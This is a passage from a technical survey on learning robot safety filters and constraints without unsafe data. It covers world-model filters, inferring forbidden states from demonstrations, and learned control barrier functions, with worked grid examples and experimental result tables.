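The learned model was far from perfect. Apples flickered in and out of view, long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours, and the model generated blocks in arbitrary places if none were visible at the start. Planning a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. Rahtz and colleagues also chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the actual arena, which would not be possible if a fall did real damage. The counts of unsafe events during training don't include those tests.

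### Learning failures inside a world model

By 2025, researchers were using learned models of this kind to build safety filters for real robots. Nakamura and colleagues built one to protect an open bag of sweets, and they labelled failures by hand in recorded images rather than imagined ones.

They first checked the method on a simulated car whose true safety boundary they could compute. After 2,000 random runs, some of which hit the obstacle, the filter wrongly accepted 0.3 percent of all states and wrongly rejected 2.1 percent. About 22 percent of the states were truly unsafe, so it missed roughly one dangerous state in 70. With the real robot, a policy that picked up the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. The filter reduced this to 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. It did not hinder a better policy, which spilled a single sweet in 15 attempts with or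 without the filter.

Seo and colleagues, who added a measure of the model's uncertainty, also tested their filter on Jenga, in which a robot arm had to pull a block from a tower without toppling it. When they replayed actions that had previously toppled the tower, their filter prevented more collapses than one that ignored uncertainty. The number of failures in the training data varied greatly between tests.

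| Test | Recorded runs | Runs that include a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rahtz and colleagues, arena with safe runs only | fewer than 15,000 | 0 |
| Seo and colleagues, simulated car, unseen forbidden area | 1,000 | 0 |
| Seo and colleagues, simulated car, round obstacle | 1,050 | up to 50 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, real bag of sweets | 1,300 | 150 |
| Seo and colleagues, real Jenga tower | 720 | 90 |

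Both tests without failures were simulations with a visible boundary at a fixed place. In both tests on real robots, about one run in eight ended in a failure. Spilled sweets and fallen blocks do little harm, so the researchers could cause them to collect examples of failure. Without such examples, Nakamura and colleagues' filter could protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict from safe data.

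Other work from 2025 changes how people specify the danger or how the filter responds to it. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user show an already trained robot an image of a state to avoid. The filter is trained on images drawn from the world model's own data, so its training doesn't cover failures missing from that data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) turns the learned safety value into a barrier function, so the filter can adjust actions smoothly instead of switching to a backup policy at the last moment, as other filters do.

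### Dangers that the model cannot picture

Rahtz and colleagues' agent could learn about the cliff because the approach to it was visible. They point out that some hazards have no visible approach. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost as soon as its grip opens. If the model has never seen a cup break, it might show one landing intact, and the person would label the drop harmless. Rahtz and colleagues suggest training the model with plastic cups in the hope that it generalises.

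Nakamura and colleagues' results show how uncertain that is. Their filter, trained on one brand of sweets in a red bag, still worked when the bag was green or purple. It failed to prevent spills with two kinds of sweets from another brand, whose bags were stiffer, though with one of them it began to intervene before the sweets fell. The filter was evidently better at recognising that bags looked alike than at predicting how each would move.

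A false prediction can also look normal. For example, Seo and colleagues' world model predicted that a car in an unseen forbidden area would return to a safe spot. A check on whether the predicted state resembles the training data will not catch this error, because the state does resemble it. In the test with 1,000 safe runs, such a check rejected only 56 percent of the unsafe states, while a check based on the networks' disagreement about the transition rejected 95 percent.

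Disagreement between the networks doesn't reveal an error if they are all wrong in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement stayed low across the map, and the earlier filters let the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter uses recent prediction errors to set a radius around the next predicted state and rates the action by the lowest safety value within that radius. On the slippery patch, larger errors widened the radius, and the car turned away in time.

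This requires the error to appear before the harm. The car had to drive onto the patch and detect that it was moving too fast while it could still turn. The dropped cup would give no such warning. Cao and Bansal's mathematical guarantee also limits only how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not the number of collisions.

In other cases, the images don't show the danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a test in which a robot had to lift a pan before it overheated. When the robot's filter used only an ordinary colour camera, which doesn't show heat, the robot failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials. When the filter used an infrared camera as well, the robot succeeded every time.

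Even if the sensors register the danger, the world model can lose that information when it compresses the images. A safe and an unsafe state may then have the same compressed description, and the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this overlap by grouping similar descriptions and actions into cells and calculating the share of safe examples that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe example. If a cell holds 40 safe examples and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject all 41 to reject the unsafe one. The paper also compares three ways of using the safety labels in a visual navigation task. A separate network trained only on those labels rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

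Mootz and colleagues also set the filter's threshold so that it accepts a new unsafe action with a probability of at most δ. This requires at least 1/δ − 1 examples of unsafe actions that the networks have not trained on, which is 19 examples for a limit of 5 percent and 99 for 1 percent. The guarantee assumes that future unsafe actions come from the same distribution as these examples, so it doesn't cover kinds of danger missing from them.

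## Inferring forbidden states from what demonstrators avoid (from 2018)

People can also reveal where danger lies through the routes they choose, without labelling anything. If a driver goes around a wood when driving through it would have been quicker, there may be something dangerous in the wood. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this reasoning into a method for finding forbidden states from demonstrations that never enter them.

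### Why every cheaper path must break a rule

The learner has to know what the demonstrator was trying to minimise, such as distance or effort. It also needs a dynamics model, the limits on the actions, and the start and goal of each task, but it doesn't know which states are forbidden. If a demonstration keeps the minimised quantity as low as the rules permit, any path that lowers it further while obeying all the known rules must break an unknown one, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. These paths give the learner examples of violations without anyone having to carry them out.

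To find such paths, Chou and colleagues treat each path, with all its positions and actions, as one point in a high-dimensional space. The lower-cost paths form a region of that space. *Hit-and-run sampling* starts at a point in the region, picks a random direction, moves a random distance that keeps it inside the region, and repeats. In the long run, it samples all parts of the region evenly. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the region is an ellipsoid, and solving a quadratic equation gives how far the sampler can move each way. In harder cases, the sampler tries a distance and shortens it if the new path's cost is too high or the path breaks a known rule.

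A path that scores better than a demonstration on the task objective must contain a forbidden state, but this doesn't show which state it is. If ten states on the path are in doubt, the path rules out only one of the 1,024 possible combinations, the one in which all ten are allowed. The sampler therefore also looks for better-scoring paths that differ from a demonstration in only a few states. If just one state differs, that state must be forbidden.

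To combine this evidence, Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The values must meet two conditions:

- The sum of O(z) over the cells of each demonstration is 0.
- The sum of O(z) over the cells of each cheaper path is at least 1.

Solving an integer program, an optimisation problem over whole numbers, gives values that fit. Many solutions may exist, so the algorithm also sets each unvisited cell to 0 in turn and checks whether any solution remains. If none does, that cell must be forbidden.

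### Three demonstrations on a small grid

Suppose that a robot moves up, down, left or right on a grid with rows A to C and columns 1 to 7, and that each move costs 1. An expert gives three demonstrations:

- from B1 to B4 through A1, A2, A3 and A4, in five moves
- from C2 to A2 through B2, in two moves
- from B4 to B7 through A4, A5, A6 and A7, in five moves

The only shorter path from B1 to B4 runs through B2 and B3, so at least one of these cells is forbidden. The expert crossed B2 on the way from C2 to A2, so B2 is allowed and B3 must be forbidden.

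The trip from B4 to B7 is ambiguous. The shorter path runs through B5 and B6, but no demonstration enters either cell, so B5, B6 or both could be forbidden.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| B | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed | one or both forbidden | one or both forbidden | allowed |
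| C | unknown | allowed | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The nine unvisited cells allow 512 combinations of floor and pit, and the lower-cost paths that the expert didn't take reduce these to 192. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the six cells of the bottom row, where the expert had no reason to go. No demonstration or lower-cost path crosses them, so each could be a floor or a pit. Another demonstration could settle the middle row. For instance, if the expert walked from C5 to A5 through B5, B6 would have to be forbidden.

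### What demonstrations cannot identify

Chou and colleagues ran a similar test on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, and the robot could also move diagonally. They counted how many possible forbidden sets fitted the evidence.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations alone | Sets that also fit the cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
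| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations could not distinguish between the three remaining sets, because no task on this grid has a more efficient path that crosses only one of the two cells still in doubt.

Chou and colleagues also prove a general limit on which states the learner can show to be forbidden. To show that a state is forbidden, the learner needs a path that does better on the demonstrator's objective than the demonstration and on which every other state is known to be allowed. This path must enter and leave the forbidden region within a single step, so the learner can be certain only about states close to the edge. For a robot that moves at most half a metre per step, these are the outer half metre of the region. Identifying this whole rim would be enough to keep the robot out, but the learner can't do so when the objective is to minimize path length. No shorter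 path enters a long straight wall at just one point, so most of the wall stays uncertain.

If a single solution is needed, the integer program can be set to favour maps in which neighbouring cells have similar values. This gave more accurate maps in the experiments, but the values it fills in are not guaranteed. Another remedy is to collect more informative demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that fits a Gaussian process to the existing demonstrations, samples possible constraints from it, and uses them to generate such demonstrations.

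A good choice of variables can also help. In one test by Chou and colleagues, a robot on hilly ground slipped wherever the slope was 0.05 or more. When the learner searched for forbidden slopes instead of forbidden places, it found the limit exactly from one demonstration. That limit also applied to hillsides the demonstrator had never been near, as long as slope was what made the robot slip.

### A policy's shortcuts as negative examples

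A grid becomes impractical with many state variables. *Inverse constraint learning* with neural networks replaces the grid with a learned function and the path sampler with a policy that looks for shortcuts. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe a common version, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, as a game between a policy and a constraint c:

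1. The policy learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint. At the start, nothing is forbidden.
2. A network learns a new constraint that is high in states the policy visits and low in states the expert visits. It maximises J(policy, c) − J(expert, c), where J is the expected total of c along a path.
3. The policy trains again under the new constraint, and the cycle repeats.

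On the small grid, the first policy would walk straight from B1 to B4. The expert visits B2 but not B3, so the network correctly learns to forbid B3. The next policy has to go around B3, and the routes through the top and bottom rows are equally short. If it goes through C3 and C4, the network learns to forbid those cells too, because no demonstration enters them. Chou and colleagues' method would leave them undecided, because the expert's not taking an equally short detour is no evidence that the detour is dangerous. The neural version therefore tends to forbid states needlessly wherever the expert chose one of several equally good routes.

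The policy also has to take shortcuts through forbidden states in the early rounds, even though the expert never enters them. Outside a simulator, the learner would be committing the violations that the demonstrations were supposed to make unnecessary.

### The learned constraint includes irrecoverable states

A driver who never hits the obstacle also never drives toward it at 80 km/h from 20 m away, because a crash would then be certain. The demonstrations therefore look the same whether the driver is avoiding contact or avoiding every state from which contact is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that the two aims have the same best policies. A policy that avoids harm cannot pass through an irrecoverable state, and any policy that avoids all irrecoverable and hazardous states also avoids harm.

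They then show that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers this larger set, which control engineers call the *backward reachable tube*. The ideal classifier outputs the logarithm of the ratio of how often the unconstrained policy visits a state to how often the expert does. The proof assumes that both act with some randomness, so that the policy occasionally visits every state and the expert visits every state from which harm is avoidable. The ratio is then infinite in the hazardous and irrecoverable states and finite everywhere else.

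Real experts don't cover the safe region so thoroughly. A cautious driver who always slows down 60 m before an obstacle leaves no data on driving at 80 km/h between 30.9 and 60 m from it, so a classifier is likely to reject those safe states too. In practice, the learned forbidden set is closer to the irrecoverable states plus any safe states the expert didn't visit.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to steer around a circular obstacle despite disturbances. One car could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. They trained a constraint for each car on about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and compared it with the exact irrecoverable set, which they computed on a grid of eight million points. The learned sets resembled the exact ones, and the less agile car had the larger set. The researchers attribute the errors to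 limited coverage, since each additional task meant training another policy. For the agile car, the irrecoverable set was hardly larger than the obstacle. They suggest that this is why earlier researchers, who often used agile systems, thought they were recovering the obstacle itself.

This matters when someone uses a learned constraint on another system. Suppose the braking car's constraint comes from demonstrations on a wet road, where it needs 61.7 m to stop from 80 km/h. On a dry road, the same constraint needlessly excludes every state between 30.9 and 61.7 m at that speed. Conversely, a filter that learned the dry limit and checks only the current state would accept the car at 40 m on a wet road, although a crash is certain. A planner that simulates wet braking would predict that the car will cross the learned boundary, and would reject the state in time. Qadri and colleagues analyze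 policies trained to stay out of the learned set under the new dynamics. Such policies avoid the real danger but can be overcautious, especially when the new system is more agile than the demonstrator's.

One possible remedy is to collect demonstrations from several systems and keep only the states that every learned constraint forbids. With wet and dry roads, this would still leave a limit of 30.9 m at 80 km/h. Only a very agile system would reduce the forbidden set to the obstacle itself.

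### Using the constraint to train a barrier function

A set of irrecoverable states is what a safety filter needs if the filter will run on the same system. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a learned constraint to label the training data for a neural barrier function. The method starts from expert demonstrations, a dynamics model and a *reference controller*, which steers toward the goal without regard to safety.

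In each round, a policy takes the action closest to the reference controller's that doesn't break the current constraint. Yang and Sibai then train the constraint network's output toward +1 on the states this policy visits and −1 on the expert's. After the last round, they run the reference controller in simulation from random starting states, use the constraint network to label the states it visits, and train the barrier function on those labels.

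They tested it on a simple robot that moves in a plane, an inverted pendulum, a car that steers at constant speed and a quadrotor. The table compares the result with a barrier function trained on true labels and with ROCBF, a method that places its negative labels at the edge of the demonstrations. Each entry gives the percentage of runs that collided, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Task | Labels from learned constraint | True labels | ROCBF |
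|---|---|---|---|
| Planar robot | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 | 0.0 / 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Car | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0.0 |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones on the three simpler tasks, but the quadrotor still crashed in about one run in six. Part of the problem was that, until the last round of training, the policy chose from a coarse grid of actions instead of using a barrier function. When the policy used the barrier function in every round, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3 percent and its success rate rose to 87.6 percent, but training took about a quarter longer.

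These tests suited the method because Yang and Sibai's experts were reference controllers with a safety filter, so they deviated from the reference controller only in response to danger. Yang and Sibai point out that if an expert deviates for some other reason, the network will learn to forbid the safe states that the expert skipped. The results also depended heavily on the threshold that separates safe labels from unsafe ones, which they set between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the task.

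### Learning without recovering a constraint

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, do not try to identify the forbidden set. Their method, SafeQIL, adjusts the value estimates of Q-learning according to how familiar a state is. A classifier gives each state a probability φ that it comes from the demonstrations, and the reward at each step becomes

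φ · (task reward) + (1 − φ) · log φ.

In a fully familiar state, the learner receives only the task reward. At φ = 0.1, it receives a tenth of the task reward minus about 2.1. A further term penalises any value estimate for an unfamiliar state that exceeds the estimate for the closest demonstrated state. This keeps the learner from expecting high rewards in states the demonstrators never visited.

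Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, with humans steering by keyboard. They compared SafeQIL with a learner that ignored safety and with several other methods, including VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over possible constraints. Each table entry gives the average reward, followed by the safety cost.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | No constraint | Human |
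|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals among hazards | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Pressing buttons | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Pushing a box | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30 to 93 percent compared with the unconstrained learner. But the human demonstrators had no violations, and no learner came close to that on the goal, button or box tasks. On the button and box tasks, SafeQIL also earned negative reward, so its lower cost came with failure at the task. Across three training runs, its cost on the button task varied by more than the average cost. SafeQIL also needs to practise, and it can enter hazardous states while doing so.

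### Learning from observed positions

Demonstrations usually record what the expert did as well as where the expert went. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, use only the states, with no actions and no safety labels. They build on adversarial imitation, in which a classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's while the learner tries to become indistinguishable from the expert. Their classifier has to take the form

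D(s, s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + αh(s),

where s′ is the state after s and α is a positive constant. D is negative when h falls faster than a barrier function allows. Training pushes h above zero on the expert's states and below zero on the learner's, so the classifier doubles as a boundary function.

This labelling treats everything the learner does as unsafe, which is reasonable while the learner still performs poorly. Once it imitates well, it visits the same states as the expert, and those states can then be labelled both safe and unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues call the labelling a simplifying assumption.

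Small cars trained in a simulated maze whose walls moved between runs, and were then tested with a wall in a new position. Three imitation methods had no collisions when they used the barrier form. Without it, two of them collided in 20.5 and 12.3 percent of runs, while the third still had no collisions. The best planner without a barrier earned a reward of 0.455, compared with 0.338 for the same planner with one.

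They also tested a real car in four obstacle layouts, after training in simulation on a few recorded real paths.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Learned policy with barrier | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Planner | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Planner with barrier | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Only the planner with a barrier was both safe and useful. Twenty trials without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 percent. Training also included collisions with the simulated walls, so the learner encountered the hazards that were missing from the demonstrations. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that the method can become too cautious if the expert shows only a few of the valid ways to do a task.

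### Cheaper paths in a learned model

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn the dynamics from demonstrations, so they need neither real violations nor a hand-built simulator. Their method is a new version of the argument that if an expert passes up a better path, that path must be forbidden. They take a short stretch of a demonstration, add random noise to the expert's actions, and use the learned model to predict where the new actions would lead. If the predicted result is better than the expert's, they train the constraint network to reject that path.

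A short path can look better just because its bad consequences come later, as when a car speeds up on the way into a dead end. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the estimated value of the final state to the rewards along the path. They prove that if the expert is globally optimal and both the model and this value are exact, any better path must contain a forbidden state.

They also use the expert's path as evidence. If that path is optimal, any small change that would increase the reward must violate a constraint. So where the expert passes up nearby reward, training moves the learned boundary close to the path.

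In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method whose training data can include violations, reached 0.43. A robot that planned with the new maps still spent 4 to 9 percent of its time in forbidden areas because it cut corners. The figure was 14 to 21 percent for ICSDICE and up to 6 percent with the true map. On five simulated robots with more complex bodies, violations were 35 to 97 percent lower than with ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, they fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per thousand, while the average reward fell by about a tenth.

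The model's predictions become less reliable the further a path is from the demonstrations. The proof also shows only that at least one state on a better path is forbidden, but training raises the average constraint value along the whole path, so the model can classify harmless states as forbidden.

### Imperfect demonstrators with unknown preferences

All the methods that rely on lower-cost paths depend on the demonstrator's competence. If the expert on the small grid went round B3 out of habit, the learner would forbid a harmless cell. To allow for this, Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration may cost up to 1 + δ times the optimum, and they count a path as a violation only if it costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. For the five-move detour and δ = 0.5, the limit is 3.3 moves, so the three-move path still counts as a violation. At δ = 1, the limit falls to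 2.5 moves, so the path no longer counts and the learner learns nothing about B3.

They tested a softer version on people driving a simulated car. Paths that improved on the human's objective value by more than 10 percent counted as certain violations, and paths that improved on it slightly counted as possible violations. The resulting map had the largest error of any in their experiments.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that even slightly suboptimal demonstrations can affect the inferred boundary. In one test, a simulated robot had to stay on one side of a line at −3. The learner was given the form of this constraint and had to estimate only the line's position from a single demonstration. It estimated −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another, whose demonstration appeared to be further from optimal. The second estimate excluded almost a full unit of safe ground.

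A wrong assumption about costs can mislead the learner even if the demonstrator is perfect. Suppose B3 is muddy but allowed, and entering it costs as much as four ordinary moves. The straight path from B1 to B4 then costs 6, so the expert still takes the five-move detour, which costs 5. A learner that assigns every move a cost of 1 will infer that B3 is forbidden.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner knows these costs. Its method, MOCI, groups demonstrators by preference and estimates each group's preferences along with a set of forbidden cells shared by all groups. It assumes that people are more likely to take paths they find more rewarding. Under this assumption, forbidding an unvisited cell on an attractive route makes the observed paths more probable, and MOCI forbids the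 cell if the increase exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too low, MOCI also forbids cells that people merely dislike.

In a grid world with water as the forbidden terrain, Shah and colleagues mixed ten paths from a walker who preferred grass with ten from one who preferred rocks. MOCI marked the water as forbidden, but also some dry cells that neither walker had visited. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, it identified 95.5 percent of the forbidden cells, and 13 percent of the cells it marked were harmless. A version that assumed one shared set of preferences, instead of sorting the walkers into groups, did almost as well, at 93.5 and 14 percent.

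## Placing a buffer of undesired states around the danger (from 2020)

A learner can infer danger from what demonstrators avoid only if it has extra knowledge, such as the demonstrators' cost function or a simulator in which a policy can take the shortcuts they refused. A buffer zone is a more direct approach. It is a band of forbidden states that every path into danger must cross. Someone still has to decide where the band lies and how thick it is.

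### Three conditions on a barrier function

Yang and colleagues list three conditions that a barrier function h has to meet under a given policy:

- *Start:* h is zero or more in every state where the system may begin.
- *Danger:* h is negative in every dangerous state.
- *Staying:* from every state s where h is zero or more, the policy's next state s′ satisfies (h(s′) − h(s))/Δt + α(h(s)) ≥ 0.

Here Δt is the time between two decisions, and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Yang and colleagues use α(h) = λh, which turns the staying condition into h(s′) ≥ (1 − λΔt)h(s). If λΔt is 0.1, h may fall by at most a tenth of its current value at each step, so the system can approach the boundary but never cross it. If λΔt were above 1, the condition would let h become negative, so λ can be at most 1/Δt.

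The start condition puts the system on the accepted side of the boundary, the staying condition keeps it there, and the danger condition ensures that this side contains no dangerous states. Safe data and a dynamics model are enough to test the first two conditions at the recorded states. But the danger condition seems to need dangerous examples, since a function that equals 1 everywhere meets the other two conditions and accepts every state.

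### Wrapping the demonstrations in a layer

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, compute the negative examples instead of collecting them. They assume a known dynamics model and recordings of an expert who never leaves the safe set. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius ε around every recorded state. Together, the balls form the region that the data cover. If a ball reaches into a known hazard, shrink the balls or drop that state.
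2. Surround this region with a layer and label every state in the layer unsafe. A program picks points in the layer at random or on a grid, so nothing has to go there.
3. Remove the "safe" label from the recorded states nearest the layer, which leaves a gap.
4. Find a function h that is at least γ_safe at the remaining safe examples and at most −γ_unsafe at the layer points. It must also meet the staying condition, with some margin, at every recorded state when the system takes the expert's recorded action.

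The gap is there because h can't change sign instantly. Let L be the steepest slope allowed, so that h changes by at most L times the distance between two states. Between a safe example and a layer point, h has to fall by at least γ_safe + γ_unsafe. This takes a distance of at least

(γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L.

A steeper function would fit into a narrower gap, but it could also change more between samples. Suppose every state in the layer lies within ε̄ of a layer point. Between points, h can rise by up to Lε̄, so it is certain to be negative throughout the layer only if Lε̄ is less than γ_unsafe. By the same reasoning, h is zero or more throughout the balls around the safe examples if Lε is at most γ_safe. Adding the two inequalities shows that the gap must be wider than ε + ε̄, so a narrow gap requires dense samples.

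Robey and colleagues verified all their conditions on a system with two state variables, where harm begins if either variable exceeds 1. The expert circles the origin at radii of 0.267 to 0.333, and the layer points lie on circles with radii of 0.1 and 0.5. Safe and unsafe examples are therefore 0.167 apart. The other settings are γ_safe = 0.1, γ_unsafe = 0.3, ε = 0.0167 and ε̄ = 0.0333, which limit L in three ways:

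- It must be at least 0.4/0.167 = 2.4 for h to fall far enough across the gap.
- It must be at most 0.1/0.0167 = 6 for h to stay non-negative around the safe examples.
- It must be below 0.3/0.0333 = 9 for h to stay negative in the layer.

Any slope limit between 2.4 and 6 therefore works. At a limit of 6, the gap could have been as narrow as 0.067.

The learned function accepts a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. The demonstrations cover a ring from 0.13 to 0.47, so the method rejects nearly half of the area it has data for. It also rejects much harmless space outside the data, because the layer marks the edge of the data, which may not be where danger begins. Here the layer is at radius 0.5, only halfway to the harm.

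The hole in the middle of the ring is also harmless, and Robey and colleagues offer a way to handle it. The hole needs no unsafe labels because every path from it to the harm passes through the ring, where the controller can hold the system. They describe any region that can do without such labels as a set that the accepted region *filters*.

The staying condition also affects what the expert should demonstrate. In this example, some demonstrations begin near the layer and move back toward the circles, because h has to rise along such paths. If the expert only drove far from the layer, the demonstrations would provide no evidence that recovery is possible near it.

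### From two dimensions to aircraft and cameras

The number of samples needed to cover a region with balls grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a region one unit across and a radius of 0.0167, it is on the order of 60², or 3,600, in two dimensions and 60⁶, or about 47 billion, in six. Robey and colleagues point out that demonstrations reduce the problem by restricting it to the states that matter for the task.

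The method was tested on two aircraft that must stay at least 0.5 units apart, with six variables describing their positions and headings. In one set of demonstrations, a controller that already used a hand-derived barrier function steered the aircraft from 400 starting positions. In the other, people steered both aircraft in a browser. The negative examples were random states with the aircraft within 0.55 units of each other, 10 percent more than the minimum separation. Some of these states were collisions, but nobody had to fly the aircraft into them because they were generated as lists of numbers.

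In the tests, the aircraft started on a head-on collision course. The functions learned from either set of demonstrations steered them clear of each other from every starting position, and kept them farther apart than the hand-derived function did. Here h was a neural network, and its training penalized breaking each condition instead of strictly requiring that it hold, so the evidence for its safety is the simulated flights. The designers also had a formula for the danger from the outset.

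Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extend the approach to imperfect models and sensors. They assume known limits on the errors of both, and subtract the worst effect of these errors from the left side of the staying condition. The larger the possible errors, the wider the margin by which an action must satisfy the original condition.

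They also assign the unsafe labels differently, because a layer around high-dimensional data is hard to sample. Their program lists the 200 nearest neighbours of each recorded state and counts how often each state appears in the lists of others. States at the edge of the data appear in few lists, and the program relabels them as unsafe. In the driving tests, it relabelled 40 percent of the recorded states. The expert had visited all of these states without harm, so they were certainly recoverable, but relabelling them shrank the accepted region.

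The tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the learned controller steered and a built-in one handled the speed. All the training data came from one course. When the learned controller was given the car's exact state, one run on a new course ended in a collision. In another version, a network used camera images to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre, with an assumed error of at most 0.1. This controller's deviations compared less well with those of the expert, which was given the true position.

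Lindemann and colleagues concede that satisfying all the conditions may be impossible in practice, in which case the proof does not apply. The edge of the demonstrations can also be a poor indicator of where danger begins. Their method, ROCBF, is the one that collided so often in Yang and Sibai's comparison.

### A band that every path must cross

Yang and colleagues replace the danger condition with the requirement that h be negative in the band of *potentially dangerous* states in front of the danger. The proof that this is enough takes four steps:

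1. The agent starts in a state where h is zero or more.
2. The staying condition then keeps h at zero or more in the next state, and so in every later state.
3. Because h is negative throughout the band, the agent never enters the band.
4. Because the agent can't reach danger without entering the band, it never reaches danger.

The proof does not constrain h inside the dangerous region, where h could even be positive, so the training data needs no dangerous examples. But if a gust of wind blows an agent through the band and into danger, h is not a reliable warning.

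Yang and colleagues call their method CBFIRL, and it uses two losses. The *barrier loss* trains h on demonstrated states and band states:

sum over demonstrated states of max(−h(s), 0) + sum over band states of max(h(s), 0).

A demonstrated state adds to the loss only if h is negative there, and a band state only if h is positive there. The loss has no margins like Robey and colleagues' γ_safe and γ_unsafe, so a function that is zero everywhere also has zero loss. The trained function did not collapse to zero, since it was negative near the obstacles in a map for one state of the racecar task.

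The *derivative loss* trains the policy to meet the staying condition:

sum over visited states with h(s) ≥ 0 of max(−(h(s′) − h(s))/Δt − λh(s), 0).

For example, let λ be 1 and Δt be 0.1. If h falls from 0.5 to 0.45 in one step, the loss is zero. If it falls to 0.40, the loss is 0.5, even though h still classifies the new state as safe. The loss therefore corrects the policy for approaching the boundary too fast, before it crosses.

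Training begins with h and an ordinary imitation policy from AIRL, an adversarial imitation method that infers a reward from demonstrations. Training then continues on the policy's own loss plus the derivative loss multiplied by a weight w.

Yang and colleagues compared the two policies on 100 simulated runs per task, with moving obstacles. The figures are collisions per run, so they can exceed 1.

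| Task | Collisions, AIRL | Collisions, CBFIRL | Goal reached, AIRL | Goal reached, CBFIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racecar, 8 obstacles | 0.58 | 0.49 | 97% | 95% |
| Racecar, 16 obstacles | 1.00 | 0.80 | 63% | 64% |
| Drone, 32 obstacles | 0.61 | 0.31 | 34% | 30% |

The reductions were about 16, 20 and 49 percent, with little change in how often the agent reached its goal. The drone result is less certain than it looks, because the improvement is smaller than the standard deviation of AIRL's collision rate, which was 0.40.

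The method comes with a proof that it avoids collisions, but it still had about one collision every two runs on the easiest task. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the balance between safety and reaching the goal. The staying condition is only one term in a sum, so the policy can violate it whenever that improves the other terms by more. They suggest adding a shield that overrides unsafe actions.

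The band is another likely cause, because its distance threshold is the same at every speed. A fast agent just outside the threshold may be unable to turn away in time, and then no policy can satisfy the staying condition. The 1,024 band states were also sparse. Even with a single obstacle, the racecar's state has eight variables, and a grid of 1,024 points in eight dimensions would have fewer than three values per variable.

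The code that generated these states needed to know where the obstacles were. Yang and colleagues intend demonstrators to supply such states in real applications, for example by placing a car near an obstacle. Until someone tests that, the experiments show only that a learner can learn without visiting the danger when its designer already knows where the danger is.

### A band that the learner can leave but cannot jump

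A program can fill the band with any states, including crashes. But if a robot or a person has to visit the states to record them, the states must be recoverable, or collecting them is as dangerous as visiting the hazard. If someone visited 1,024 states and each had a 1 percent chance of being irrecoverable, the recording would cause about ten crashes on average. The example store would then have the same drawback as Lipton and colleagues' danger store, which is filled with states from real failures.

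Near-danger states avoid this problem because a system with a good enough backup policy can visit them and return. The irrecoverable states lie beyond them, and the learner doesn't need labels for those states.

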